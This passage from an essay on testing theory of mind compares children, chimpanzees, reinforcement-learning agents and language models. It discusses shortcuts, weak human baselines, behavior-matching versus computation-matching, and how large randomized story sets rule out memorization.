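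Whether this excuses the model depends on whether theory of mind includes inferring that someone who looks at a thing knows about it. Chimpanzees have to make a similar inference in competitive feeding. If theory of mind does include it, the added sentence stated what GPT-4 was supposed to infer. Even so, the failure was narrower than it first appeared, because GPT-4 could reason correctly from what the woman knew once the story stated it.

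### Children, animals and machines

The same score is different evidence for different subjects because they bring different experience to the test. The chimpanzees in the two-bag experiment had years of experience with rivals but too few trials to learn much during the test. A child hears the Sally-Anne story once or twice, after several years of family life. The Overcooked agents trained for 15 million steps, or about 37,500 episodes, in the same game researchers then used to test them. A chimpanzee that succeeds must have applied something it learned elsewhere, whereas a trained agent may succeed only because it practiced the game.

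A failure is easier to explain in a child than in an agent that learned only from reward. A four-year-old already knows that objects stay where people put them and that boxes hide things, so a wrong answer has fewer possible causes. An agent that had to learn all of this from reward can make the same wrong move because of any gap in what it learned. Language models, like children, start the test with general knowledge and get no practice during it, but their training data also includes descriptions of the test.

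In a fairer comparison, researchers would train agents in a wide range of other tasks, teach them what boxes and walls do, and then give them a handful of test trials with no further learning. They would also need better human data. Ackerman's ten players came from online groups interested in AI alignment, and he uses them only to confirm that the game is playable. The human reference for MuSeToM consists of three computer science students.

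People can also use shortcuts to pass theory of mind tests. Gurney and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants respond faster when a figure on the screen can see the same dots they can. This could be automatic perspective taking, but the figure may just direct attention, since an arrow in its place has the same effect. Gurney and colleagues doubt that any widely accepted test, for children or adults, is free of such problems. Aru and colleagues add that adults fall back on simple rules when they are busy with something else. It would be unreasonable to require that no simpler rule could explain a machine's success, because people can't meet that standard either.

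We have better reason to interpret human behavior generously, because other people have brains like ours and grow up in similar ways. When they do what we would do, the cause is probably similar. This argument is weaker for chimpanzees and much weaker for a neural network, so evidence from inside the network matters more. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler et al., 2025) studies artificial agents much as biologists study animals, by analyzing their behavior together with their internal activity. In a virtual world with predators and patches of food, agents with no built-in model of the world showed planning-like behavior that a graph of their rewards would not have revealed.

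### Whether prediction is enough

A natural reply to all these doubts is that an agent has a theory of mind if it reliably predicts what others will do, in new situations and for new purposes, because there is nothing more to having one. We credit other people, including children, with the ability on the same evidence, without examining their neurons. De Haan and colleagues explicitly take this position and, following Alan Turing, treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it. On this view, a method that works in every case doesn't count as a shortcut, and the finding that a language model uses the same machinery for beliefs and photographs is no objection. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) uses the term "behavior-matching" for the corresponding approach to testing and contrasts it with "computation-matching", which tests whether a model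 reaches its answers in the way people do.

This definition is hard to fault, since a requirement that could never affect what an agent does would be useless to a tester. But the definition covers new situations in general, and a test contains only some of them. In the food competition, an agent that compares positions and one that traces the dominant's line of sight can score the same in a test without walls, then differ when a wall is added. How an agent produces its answers therefore matters even to someone who cares only about behavior, because it is the best available guide to what the agent will do in untested cases. De Haan and colleagues accept a version of this point when they say that criticism like Ullman's still makes sense, because a model's lack of understanding shows up in its responses.

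Behavior alone can eventually settle a good deal. A story with 20 events, each of which a character either sees or misses, has about a million versions, and one with 60 has about 10¹⁸, too many for any agent to memorize the answers. An agent that succeeded on a large random sample of these versions, with new sources of information and new goals, would almost certainly have some internal record of what the character has seen and use it to predict what the character will do. A critic who denied that this record was a belief attribution would have to say what else the agent should be able to do.
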